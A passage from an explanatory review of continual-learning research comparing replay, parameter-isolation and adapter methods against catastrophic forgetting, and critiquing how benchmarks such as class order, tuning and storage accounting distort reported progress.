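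On CIFAR-10, GDumb learned from 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and did better than earlier specialised methods that had the same buffer and also saw all the other images. The scores of those methods in that test are therefore no evidence that their weights had kept anything useful from the images they did not store. Generative replay did even worse, scoring 15.3 per cent against 15.0 for plain training, although it used more than ten times as much memory as the buffer.

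The third row is better evidence of retention. BiC, the method with the bias correction, finished with an average accuracy of 46.9 per cent over all 100 classes, against 24.1 per cent for GDumb. Both could store 2,000 images, so BiC's weights must have retained something from the images it didn't store.

*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) objects that GDumb is not a valid continual-learning method because it starts from scratch for every new task. That is true, but starting from scratch also makes GDumb a useful control. A follow-up, *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), used a random mapping from pixels to features in place of the network's learned one. The random features consistently outperformed those learned in one-pass continual training.

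### When storage is cheap and computation is not

The usual buffer of 20 images per class also seems hard to justify as a practical limit. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forget Forgetting* that renting a training machine with eight high-end processors can cost over 30 dollars an hour, while storing a terabyte costs less than 25 dollars a month. They tested larger buffers on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, and compared ordinary replay with training a new network from scratch under the same storage limit.

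| Stored images per class | Share of old data | Replay | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| 100 | 20% | 66.1 | 64.7 |
| 200 | 40% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 300 | 60% | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 80% | 75.7 | 78.9 |

Making the buffer 20 times larger raises replay's score by 27 points. Keeping the old weights adds only 1 to 3 points with a small or medium buffer and lowers the score with a large one. In this experiment, the model could get most of what looks like retention from the stored images alone.

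Larger buffers also shrink the advantage of complicated methods. FOSTER, which enlarges the network during training, beat plain replay by almost 18 points with 20 images per class. With 400 images per class, it led by less than two points, and its training took four to five times as long as plain replay's.

Cho and colleagues found that the difficulty then shifts from stability to plasticity. The more old images the buffer held, the less accurately the network learned new classes. A possible reason is that new images make up a smaller share of the training data. At the tenth task, 90 old classes with 20 images each add 1,800 images to the 5,000 new ones, so about three quarters of the data are new. With 400 images each, the old classes add 36,000, and only 12 per cent of the data are new. The network can then fit most of the data without changing. Cook's pigeons did not slow down in this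 way, but new pictures usually made up half of each session.

Resetting the weights before each task restored the ability to learn, but it meant training from scratch. A partial reset takes less computation. Early in each task, Cho and colleagues selected the 80 per cent of weights that seemed least involved in the new learning and moved them halfway back to their previous values. They then averaged the weights over the rest of training. With 400 images per class, this raised accuracy from 75.7 to 77.7 per cent and took about as much computation as replay.

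### Replaying 2 per cent of the data to a language model

Replay comes closer to joint training in language models that have already learned from a great deal of text. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, fine-tuned such a model on 15 text tasks in a row, with 1,000 examples each. Their buffer held 2 per cent of the data, which is 300 examples, or 20 per task by the end. It kept the examples that surprised the model most. Surprise here is the average of how improbable the model found each token (a word or part of a word), given the ones before it:

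$$s(z) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Hazard and colleagues also gave the model two sets of small added weights, one fast and one slow. Training changes the fast set directly. After each training step, the slow set moves a small fraction of the way towards the fast one, such as 0.5%. The model uses only the slow set to answer the test questions. They compare the two sets to the fast and slow systems in McClelland's theory.

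Plain sequential training finished at 7.4 per cent, EWC at 44.8 and replay of randomly chosen examples at 69.1. Choosing the examples by surprise raised the replay result to 72.1, and adding the slow weights raised it to 75.1. Joint training reached 76.3, so random replay closed 90 per cent of the gap between sequential and joint training, and the full method closed 98 per cent. Training a separate copy of the model for each task did better than joint training, at 78.1.

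The surprise rule contributed less than these numbers suggest. The randomly filled buffer ignored task boundaries, so some tasks could crowd out others. In another test with 300 stored examples, giving each task an equal share of the buffer raised random replay from 70.6 to 72.3 per cent, and choosing by surprise added only 0.7 points. The amount of rehearsal mattered more. Cutting replay from one old example for every two new ones to one for every 16 lowered the best version from 76.1 to 69.4 per cent.

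### When to rehearse

People remember more when they space out their reviews. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies such a schedule to language models, replaying old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 "days". A day is a fixed amount of change in the weights, equal to the total over the first 24 training steps of a task. The weights change quickly early in a task, so the days are short and the replays come close together.

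On 15 tasks, with a buffer of 2 per cent, the method reached 69.4 per cent, compared with 36.0 for fine-tuning without replay, 65.1 for ordinary mixed replay and 77.8 for joint training. Feng and colleagues tested the schedule on another set of tasks by varying the spacing while keeping the amount of replay the same. Widening intervals scored 42.5, equal intervals 40.9 and shrinking intervals 37.2.

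This does not show that the model forgets as Ebbinghaus did. Feng and colleagues cite other work for the claim that language models forget quickly at first and then more slowly. They themselves measured the size of the weight changes, which were largest at the start of each task, and they call this an indirect proxy for forgetting. Lu and colleagues also space their replays by a forgetting curve, but only as a heuristic, without assuming that models forget as people do.

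Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, arrived at nearly the opposite schedule. They adapted general language models to legal or German text, and scored each old example by how much its loss had risen since the adaptation began. They scored new examples by how much the model could still learn from them, and put the highest-scoring examples of both kinds into the next batch. At the start the model has forgotten nothing, so it trains almost entirely on new text. As it forgets, the share of replay grows and goes mostly to the kinds of knowledge that are deteriorating.

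On legal text, this method cut forgetting by 43 per cent compared with replay at a constant 10 per cent, and the model learned the new material equally well, but scoring the candidates takes extra computation. The two schedules may suit different conditions, because Feng and colleagues restart theirs with each short task, while Thede and colleagues follow one long adaptation. An advantage of the second method is that it measures the losses it is meant to repair.

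### Stored data and human memory

Some object that people keep no exact archive of their past. The usual reply is that brains replay experience too. Some cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is in a particular place. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* describes recordings in which these cells repeat their patterns of activity at a faster speed while the animal rests. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* suggests that such replay, if it alternates between memories, could provide the interleaving that slow learning requires. Brain replay also seems to favor surprising or valuable events, and Hazard and colleagues based their rule on this preference.

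These findings support rehearsal as a mechanism, but a buffer still differs from human memory. It always returns the same pixels and the correct label, however old they are. The brain repeats patterns of its own activity, and people remember pictures in detail but imperfectly, as Brady's experiments showed. Brain-inspired replay is closer to this, and it scored 12 points lower than replay of stored images on Split CIFAR-100.

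Replay may not need exact copies, though. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) shrank the stored images to fit more of them into the same memory, and GDumb's final accuracy rose by between 6 and 67 per cent. This weakens the objection about fidelity but not the one about quantity, since the gain came from storing more examples.

The frequency of rehearsal differs too. In the main experiment of Hazard and colleagues, the language model trains on each stored example once or twice in every pass through a new task. Linus the pigeon saw each old picture far less often, but he rehearsed every picture he had mastered, while the model rehearsed one example in 50. It is much harder to say how often a brain replays an experience on its own.

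The amnesic patient HM kept his older memories after losing most of his hippocampus, so by then they no longer depended on the fast store. A network that loses its replay buffer, by contrast, learns the next task by plain sequential training and is again exposed to catastrophic forgetting. In McClelland's theory, the neocortex avoids this partly by learning slowly, which is why patients with hippocampal damage have great difficulty learning new facts. They can still acquire skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror.

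## Parameter isolation: giving each task its own weights

Parameter isolation stops later training from changing the weights reserved for each task. It needs no stored examples, and it can reduce forgetting to exactly zero, which neither penalties nor replay can guarantee. However, the network has to grow or it gradually runs out of free weights, and the method usually requires a label identifying the current task.

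Training a separate network for each task also prevents forgetting, but each network has to learn from scratch. Progressive networks, PackNet and learned masks are designed to prevent forgetting while letting new tasks reuse what the network has already learned.

### Progressive networks: a new column for each task

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a new network, called a column, whenever a task arrives:

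1. Train the first column on the first task and freeze its weights.
2. Add a second column with random weights. Each of its layers receives the output of the layer below, both from its own column and from the old one.
3. Train only the new column and the connections leading into it, then freeze them too.
4. Repeat for each further task, with every new column reading from all the earlier ones.

Let $a_{k,n}$ be the activity of layer $n$ in column $k$. Then

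$$a_{k,n} = f\Big(W_{k,n}\,a_{k,n-1} + \sum_{m=1}^{k-1} U_{k,m,n}\,a_{m,n-1}\Big)$$

where $W$ contains the column's own weights, $U$ the connections from older columns, and $f$ is the nonlinear step. The sum includes only earlier columns, so nothing in column 2 can affect column 1. Since column 1's weights are frozen as well, it gives the same output for the same input however many tasks follow.

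Because the method guarantees retention, Rusu and colleagues measured how much old columns help with new games. They compared the average score over all of training with that of a new network trained only on the target game, whose score is set to 100. The table gives means, with medians in brackets.

| Method | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole old network | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
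| Two columns, the old one random and untrained | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

Columns trained on earlier tasks clearly help with variants of the same game. With unrelated Atari games, two columns do about as well as fine-tuning, although fine-tuning overwrites what the network learned from the old game. A few tasks account for the large mean on the mazes, where the median is only 115. Part of the gain also comes from the network's larger size, because an untrained extra column helps in two of the three domains.

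### PackNet: prune, freeze and reuse

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, fit several tasks into one network of fixed size. After training on a task, their program sets the smallest weights in every layer to zero, for instance the smallest half. This pruning lowers accuracy, so the program retrains the surviving weights and then freezes them. For the next task, the program trains the zeroed weights, but the network can also use the frozen ones. The program then prunes the new task's weights in the same way, which frees some for the task after that.

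For each task, the program also keeps a mask, a record of which weights the task uses. To return to the first task, it switches off all the weights it added for later tasks. This restores the network exactly as it was.

Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and added three smaller tasks. The table shows error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

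| Task | Learning without forgetting | PackNet | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 39.2 | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Birds | 30.4 | 25.0 | 22.6 |
| Cars | 23.0 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Flowers | 15.2 | 9.8 | 8.7 |

PackNet came within 2.5 points of separate networks on every task and took up 595 megabytes, compared with 2,173 for four separate networks. Its ImageNet error rose once, when pruning made room for the other tasks, and then stayed the same as the network learned them. A forgetting score measured only from after pruning would miss this initial loss.

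### Hard attention to the task: learning which units to use

PackNet prunes a fixed share of the weights. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let training decide how much of the network a task needs. Their method, HAT, gives every unit a gate for each task:

$$a = \sigma(s\,e)$$

Here $e$ is a number that the network learns, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The program multiplies the unit's output by the gate value $a$. It raises $s$ during training, which pushes the gates towards 0 (off) or 1 (on). Training also penalizes each task's use of units that no earlier task uses.

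For every unit, the program remembers the highest gate value that any earlier task gave it. When a new task would change the weight between units $i$ and $j$, the program multiplies the change by

$$1 - \min(a_i, a_j)$$

If earlier tasks use both units, this is zero and the weight stays fixed. If no earlier task uses one of them, the weight can change freely without affecting the answers on earlier tasks, because the unused unit is off during all of those tasks.

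Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image collections in random order, giving each method 7.1 million weights. On their scale, a network that matches joint training scores 0 and one that performs at chance scores −1. HAT scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11, EWC −0.25 and plain training −0.66. Progressive networks forget nothing, so their shortfall must come from learning the tasks less well. Their 7.1 million weights had to be divided among eight columns in advance.

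### How quickly the free weights run out

Suppose each task takes half of the weights that are still free.

| Task | Share of the network it takes | Share still free |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 5 | 3.125% | 3.125% |

If each task takes half of the free weights, $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$ of the weights, or about 3 per cent, remain after five tasks. The sixth task gets half of those, which is one thirty-second of what the first task had. Taking a smaller share only delays the shortage. If each task takes a quarter of the free weights, about 3 per cent remain after twelve tasks.

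Later tasks need fewer weights of their own if they can use the frozen ones. In one of Mallya and Lazebnik's tests, the car task kept only 5 per cent of the network's weights as its own, and its error rose from 15.8 to just 17.8 per cent. But its error was still higher when it was added later, rising from 16.0 per cent as the first of the three added tasks to 18.3 as the second and 19.9 as the third.

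Accuracy on new tasks suffers much more over long sequences. In *AdaHAT*, Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network with HAT on 20 tasks of Permuted MNIST. It forgot almost nothing, with a backward transfer of −0.1 points, but its accuracy on new tasks was about 31 points lower than that of separate networks. In a run of 50 tasks, average accuracy began to fall steeply around the eighth task, when hardly any free weights were left.

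AdaHAT, a modified version of HAT, allows very small changes to the frozen weights, mainly to those that few tasks use. The network forgot more, with backward transfer falling to −14.7 points, but it learned new tasks almost as well as separate networks did. Average accuracy rose from 67.6 to 79.9 per cent. Linus the pigeon similarly forgot some old pictures while still learning new ones.

A network can also add weights for new tasks so that it doesn't run out of free ones. Progressive networks add a column of weights for each task, but each new column also needs connections from all the earlier ones, so the total number of weights grows roughly with the square of the number of tasks. If each set of connections between two columns is as large as a column's own weights, ten columns need 55 times the weights of one.

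### When the network has to work out the task

All three methods need the task's identity at test time to select a column or a mask. PackNet can't run every task at once, because the same units respond differently under each mask. Needing the task's identity is no problem if the situation makes the task obvious, as the picture of the garden did for Flesch's participants. But in class-incremental learning, the network has to identify the task on its own.

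Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, split the problem into two factors:

$$P(\text{class}) = P(\text{class} \mid \text{task}) \times P(\text{task})$$

Isolation protects the first factor, accuracy within a task, but does little for the second, identifying which task an input belongs to. In Split MNIST, the weights for 0 and 1 were never trained on a 7, so they may classify a 7 as a 1 with high confidence. The weights for 6 and 7 may classify it correctly with no more confidence.

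Kim and colleagues tested HAT and SupSup, a method from *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) that learns a separate mask over a network's weights for each task. When the task was unknown, they chose the class with the highest output across all tasks. The table shows percentage accuracy on Split CIFAR-100.

| Method | 10 tasks, task given | 10 tasks, task inferred | 20 tasks, task given | 20 tasks, task inferred |
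|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT | 84.0 | 41.1 | 85.0 | 25.6 |
| SupSup | 87.9 | 44.6 | 91.6 | 34.7 |
| HAT with CSI | 92.0 | 63.3 | 94.3 | 54.6 |
| SupSup with CSI | 93.0 | 65.1 | 95.3 | 60.2 |

When HAT isn't told which task an input belongs to, its accuracy falls by half with ten tasks and by more than two thirds with twenty. If its errors in identifying the task are independent of its errors in identifying the class, it picks the right task about 49 per cent of the time with ten tasks and 30 per cent with twenty. The weights for the right task are intact, but the network often uses the answer from another task's weights.

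CSI, in the lower rows, trains each task's weights to recognise images that don't belong to the task, using rotated images as stand-ins for unfamiliar ones. It recovers much of the loss. With ten tasks, both CSI versions beat the best replay method in the comparison, which scored 53.7 per cent with 2,000 stored images. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that stored examples can further improve the choice of task, but using them gives up one of isolation's advantages.

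The guarantee of zero forgetting also depends on freezing everything a task uses. Kim and colleagues reported 85.0 per cent for HAT on 20 tasks, but Wang and colleagues reported 32.4 per cent on the same image sequence in their AdaHAT study, with a backward transfer of −46 points. The reason for the difference is unclear, but one possibility is normalisation, a step that rescales activity inside the network. Its settings can change during later tasks unless the program freezes them, as PackNet does.

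### Adapters and the choice of module

Current methods usually freeze a large pretrained model and add small trainable modules called adapters. A common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, thin matrices of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000 contain 16,000 weights, or 1.6 per cent of the original number. A new task therefore takes up little space and starts with the pretrained model's general knowledge. *CLARE* (2026) uses adapters in the same way for models that control robots.

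The program still has to choose an adapter. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) compares the frozen model's representation of the input words with a simple statistical description of each task. Later training doesn't change the representation used to make this choice.

Lou, Fu and Yu (2026), in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts*, tested a more elaborate method, CaRE, on 1,000 classes of images. Each task has a small classifier in every layer, which gives a probability $p_c$ to each of that task's classes. The program calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

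$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Low entropy means the classifier is confident. With ten classes and natural logarithms, entropy is 2.30 when all classes are equally probable, and 0.50 when one class has a probability of 91 per cent and the others have 1 per cent each. CaRE selects the two tasks with the lowest entropy. Each of these tasks has its own router, a small network that picks and weights three adapters, which may come from other tasks.

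CaRE finished with 68.3 per cent accuracy after 100 tasks of ten classes each and 67.5 per cent after 200 tasks of five classes each, without being told which task each test example came from. Short tests would not have predicted the ranking of its competitors. One of them, MoAL, kept up for about 20 tasks but fell to 41.6 per cent after 100.

Much of CaRE's accuracy probably comes from the pretrained model. A far simpler method, with one adapter for all tasks and a stored prototype of each class, reached 62.2 per cent after 100 tasks, so CaRE's separate modules added only about six points. Lou and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model trained on all the tasks together, so it doesn't show how much accuracy CaRE loses by learning them in sequence.

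Choosing the right module also becomes harder as tasks accumulate. In a run of 301 tasks, the right task was among the two selected in the final layer 92 per cent of the time after ten tasks, 85 per cent after 100 and 81 per cent at the end. A model can therefore lose access to a skill even though the weights for that skill haven't changed. The modules also make the model larger. After 100 tasks, CaRE had added 91 million weights, slightly more than the pretrained model contains, and the number added grows linearly with the number of tasks.

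*CaLLM* (Celik, Vettoruzzo and Vanschoren, 2026) limits this growth in a language model. It averages the model's internal representation of a batch of text and finds the closest stored prototype. If the match is close enough, it reuses that prototype's adapter. Otherwise it creates a new adapter or, if the pool is full, overwrites the least-used one, which makes forgetting possible again. Choosing an adapter is easier than in CaRE because a batch from one task provides more evidence than a single image.

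### Frozen skills cannot improve

Freezing a task's weights also preserves its mistakes. A network that learned to tell 2 from 3 using only a few images may misread some 2s and 3s. Training on 8 and 9 might later produce better detectors for curved strokes, but the frozen weights for 2 and 3 can't use them. Under strict isolation, backward transfer is exactly zero, so later learning can't improve earlier tasks. A pianist who develops a better sense of rhythm by playing the violin can use it at the piano. Van de Ven and colleagues describe this kind of improvement as especially hard to achieve in neural networks.

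When the task is known, isolation retains more than people do, since nobody keeps every skill exactly unchanged. It is much less human-like in other respects, because people learn new things without adding a new part to the brain for each one and can often tell from the situation which skill they need. Progressive networks showed that old knowledge can still help with new tasks under isolation, but *Beyond Static Models* notes that separating tasks more strongly tends to weaken this transfer.

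Some adapter methods therefore relax the separation. In CaRE, an image from an early task can pass through adapters learned later, so later learning can improve or damage an earlier skill. Celik and colleagues varied the number of adapters available to a stream of mixed tasks and found that a moderate number, shared among similar tasks, worked better than one adapter for everything or one for each task. They think that alternating between related tasks during training acts as a form of replay, even though the program stores no old examples.

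## Re-examinations of the benchmarks

In several recent studies, researchers re-ran the standard tests under changed conditions or examined what the scores measure. The tests overstate how close networks come to human retention when they allow repeated passes through the data, leave storage uncounted, or let settings be tuned on the same sequence that is used for scoring. They understate it when they score only a network's immediate answers, because a few examples are often enough to restore a task that the network seems to have forgotten.

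### One pass through the data

In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reimplemented 19 methods in a single software library. Most of their scores came within two points of the published ones, so implementation errors probably don't explain the results they got under stricter conditions.

In most benchmarks, a network trains on each task's images many times. Li and colleagues allowed only one pass, in batches of ten images. The table shows final percentage accuracy on class-incremental CIFAR-100. WA is a replay method that corrects the bias towards new classes. The last three methods freeze a large pretrained model. L2P and CODA-Prompt train small extra inputs to the model, called prompts, and RanPAC trains a classifier on a random transformation of the model's features.

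| Method | Starting point | Many passes | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Random weights | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| WA | Random weights | 51.6 | 9.5 |
| L2P | Pretrained model | 82.9 | 79.1 |
| CODA-Prompt | Pretrained model | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| RanPAC | Pretrained model | 91.8 | 88.1 |

The many-pass column shows results from repeating each method's original experiment, so buffer sizes and other settings may differ between the columns. But the fall from 51.6 to 9.5 is too large for these differences to explain.

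Most of this fall comes from failing to learn rather than from forgetting. On CIFAR-10, EWC scored exactly 10 per cent after one pass, the same as guessing. Tests that allow many passes therefore don't show how much practice these networks need. Brady's participants also saw each picture only once, but they had a lifetime of prior knowledge. The pretrained models are thus the fairer comparison, and they lost only about four points. Repeated passes exaggerate progress mainly for networks that start from random weights.

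### Counting everything a method stores

Papers usually report replay buffer size as a number of images and often leave out other storage, such as a copy of the old network or extra weights for each task. Li and colleagues measured everything a method stores, except the main network, in megabytes.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the replay method iCaRL rose from about 35 per cent with 4 megabytes of memory to 91 per cent with 100. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so at one byte per number, 100 megabytes would hold about 32,500 images, or 65 per cent of the training set. As GDumb showed, a high score with that much stored data is weak evidence of what the weights retain.

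More storage helped the pretrained models much less. CODA-Prompt reached 83.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 with 15.7 megabytes, while L2P used more than 440 megabytes and scored lower. But the storage budget leaves out the pretrained model, which contains most of the information about images that these methods use. Uncounted storage exaggerates progress in both cases, because information from elsewhere appears to come from the learning method.

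### Tasks that mix unrelated classes

Li and colleagues also changed how classes are grouped into tasks. They used five collections of ten classes each: photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and letters. The usual version of this test treats each collection as one task. They instead shuffled all the classes before dividing them into tasks, so one task could contain dogs, aeroplanes and the digit 7.

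| Method | One collection per task | Mixed classes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 87.1 | 58.0 | −29.1 |
| DualPrompt | 73.5 | 52.8 | −20.7 |
| WA | 83.6 | 71.5 | −12.1 |
| ERACE (replay) | 85.9 | 82.7 | −3.2 |
| iCaRL (replay) | 81.2 | 81.8 | +0.6 |
| Learning without forgetting | 39.8 | 54.9 | +15.1 |
| MoE-Adapter | 52.9 | 76.8 | +23.8 |

Of the 20 variants Li and colleagues tested, 15 finished with lower scores when classes were mixed, and five finished with higher scores. Seven lost at least 12 points. Li and colleagues think that the methods with the largest losses rely on what the classes in a task have in common. A prompt trained for a whole task has to be a compromise when the classes are unrelated. MoE-Adapter can send different kinds of images to different modules, which may be why its score rose.

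A simpler explanation for some of the losses is that shuffling separates similar classes. When all ten digits arrive in one task, the network learns to tell a 3 from an 8 while it trains on both at once. Between tasks it only has to tell digits from photographs or clothing, which is easy. When shuffling puts the 3 and the 8 in different tasks, the network has to distinguish classes it never trained on together. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, grouping similar classes makes many methods look better than they would on a less orderly stream, although the five gains show that this isn't always true.

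### Settings chosen on the test sequence

Every method has settings that the experimenter must choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of EWC's penalty. Researchers usually run the whole task sequence many times with different settings, keep the best settings, and report the score on the same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that this measures how well a method can be fitted to one known sequence, whereas a continual learner is supposed to cope with unseen tasks. They add that most studies even chose the settings using the test data.

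Choosing the best of many runs raises a score even if the settings make no difference. If 30 settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the 30 scores will be about two points above the true level on average.

Cha and Cho tuned and evaluated continual learning methods on different classes. They split CIFAR-100 into two sets of 50 classes, tried 30 random combinations of hyperparameters on the first set, with five class orders for each combination, and used the best combination on the second set. They did the same with 100 classes of ImageNet, and also tested hyperparameters chosen on one dataset on the other. The whole study took about 5,000 training runs.

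Under the usual procedure, the reported results for each new method had been better than those of its predecessors. Much of that progress disappeared when settings were tuned on a different dataset from the one used for testing. FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO, the newest of the nine methods that started from random weights, mostly did worse than the older DER, which adds a new part to the network for every task. iCaRL did worse than plain replay in most cases. BEEF was so sensitive to its settings that training failed in some conditions and produced no score. Among methods with a pretrained model, successive prompt methods performed about the same, and RanPAC was usually best, but its performance sometimes dropped sharply on a dataset unlike the one used for tuning.

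These tests use half the usual number of classes, so subtracting their accuracies from the published ones wouldn't show how much the published ones are inflated. The tests do provide evidence about which methods are better, and it suggests that several years of reported gains came partly from tuning. Tuning on the test sequence clearly exaggerates progress toward human-like retention, since a person goes through a sequence of experiences once, without trial runs.

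### The order in which classes arrive

Experimenters usually test a method on three to five random class orders and report the mean. One hundred classes in ten tasks can arrive in about $10^{92}$ different ways, so nobody can check how typical those few are. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, used a test small enough to check completely. Six classes divided into three tasks of two give

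$$\frac{6!}{(2!)^3} = 90$$

possible orders. They ran every method on all 90 and compared the results with those from three commonly used random orders. The table shows accuracy on classes from CIFAR-100, in per cent, where guessing would give 16.7.

| Method | Worst of 90 orders | Best of 90 orders | Range over the three usual orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.5 | 39.0 | 26.2 to 27.5 |
| DER | 16.8 | 45.5 | 24.2 to 34.2 |
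| L2P | 71.8 | 92.5 | 83.8 to 87.3 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 72.5 | 91.2 | 79.7 to 90.7 |
| RanPAC | 98.5 | 98.8 | 98.7 to 98.8 |

EWC's scores vary by 26.5 points depending on the order, but by only 1.3 points across the three usual orders. Its worst case is also worse than DER's, although the three usual orders suggest the opposite. RanPAC's scores hardly depend on the order.

The spread is probably smaller in full-sized tests. With only six classes, one unlucky pairing affects a third of the test images, but with 100 classes, many such accidents would partly cancel out. But Lai and colleagues also built an easy and a hard order for full collections, and found wider ranges than random sampling gives. They judged which classes were similar from a language model's text representations of the class names. Orders were usually harder when similar classes shared a task and successive tasks had little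 in common.

This seems to conflict with the results from the shuffled collections, where most methods did worse when similar classes were spread across different tasks. The tests differ in size and in the kinds of images they use, and no experiment has reconciled their results.

Class order can shift the apparent gap in either direction, since a favourable order exaggerates progress and an unfavourable one exaggerates forgetting. A difference of a few points between two methods, or between a network and a person, therefore means little if it was measured on only three orders. Order also matters for people, as the garden experiment showed, so a fair comparison would give the network and the person the same order.

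### Which layers may change

Two 2026 studies found that the ranking of methods also depends on choices that researchers often treat as technical details. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) used an image network made of eight blocks of layers. They trained either all eight blocks or only the last one, two, three or six. They compared five methods, including EWC, synaptic intelligence and learning without forgetting, on five image collections with 11 task orders each. They always gave the network the task identity.

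Kendall's $\tau$ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average $\tau$ between different training depths ranged from 0.49 to 0.79, depending on the collection, so between one and three of the ten pairs formed by the five methods typically changed order. The rankings differed most between the most and least restricted networks.

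In experiments by Iordache and colleagues, forgetting generally increased as more of the network's blocks could change. A method tested with most of its network frozen can therefore appear to retain more because it can overwrite less. The experiments used the same settings at every depth, so some changes in ranking may come from settings that suit one depth better than another. The frozen blocks also had random weights, whereas in practice people usually freeze pretrained layers.

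### Where one task ends and the next begins

Real data often arrive as a continuous stream, and the experimenter decides where to cut it into tasks. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40 weeks of traffic data from a Czech internet provider to forecast one feature of the traffic ten minutes ahead. They cut the same stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days. The table shows the average error and the forgetting score, which here is a rise in error, so lower is better for both.

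| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

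With 30-day tasks, plain training causes almost no forgetting, so the other methods have little to correct. With 44-day tasks, it causes a good deal. EWC has the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. Someone who saw results for only one task length could reasonably conclude that EWC was useless, or that it was the best choice.

The errors for different task lengths are not strictly comparable, because Filat and colleagues scaled the values in each task by that task's own maximum. This doesn't affect the change in EWC's rank, because all four methods share the same scaling within each column. But the gaps at 9 and 30 days are small, and the study covers a single stream.

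Like class order, the way a data stream is divided into tasks can make the retention gap look larger or smaller. The 9-day and 30-day results also suggest that benchmarks with sharply separated tasks exaggerate how much a network would forget on some natural streams.

### Looking for knowledge inside the network

All the scores discussed so far count correct answers. A network can answer badly because it has lost what it learned, or because its last layer no longer properly uses what the earlier layers still compute. For instance, the suppression of old classes in class-incremental training can cause wrong answers even if the features that distinguish those classes are intact.

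Linear probing is a common way to tell these cases apart. The experimenter freezes every layer of the network except the last, replaces the last layer with a new one, and trains it on labelled examples of the old task. The new layer only adds up weighted features, so if it classifies the old images well, the frozen layers must still separate the classes.

A high probe score can hide forgetting, however, because some of that score may predate training on the task. Suppose a probe's accuracy on a task is 60 per cent before the network trains on it, 70 per cent straight afterwards, and 62 per cent after several later tasks. The features have then lost 8 of the 10 points that training added, even if this loss seems small beside a fall from 70 to 20 per cent in the accuracy of the network's own answers.

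*Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues, summarises an October 2025 seminar on continual learning at which Gido van de Ven presented work with Hess, Verwimp and Tuytelaars. They found that forgetting in a network's internal features can be small in absolute terms, but that it tended to be as catastrophic as forgetting in the answers when compared with how much the network had learned during the task. It also slowed the build-up of good general features over later tasks. Accuracy therefore exaggerates how much information the network loses, but probing its features without a baseline for how much it had learned makes too much of that learning appear to survive.

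### Recovery from a few examples

Relearning tests measure how quickly the whole network can regain a task. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) propose making such tests a standard part of evaluation. They trained networks on sequences of 5 to 20 image tasks and saved a copy after each task. For every task in the sequence, including those the network had not yet reached, they gave each copy 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples to train on briefly, then tested it.

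With no examples, plain sequential training often scored close to chance on earlier tasks, as usual. With five examples, it recovered most of its former accuracy and came close to methods that replayed old data throughout training. On some sequences, even one or two examples per class made a large difference.

Any network may improve on a task after seeing examples of it, so the tasks the networks had not yet been trained on served as the control. The networks improved much more on earlier tasks than on these, which means they had kept something from their first training. The Dutch controls served the same purpose in the study of Korean adoptees.

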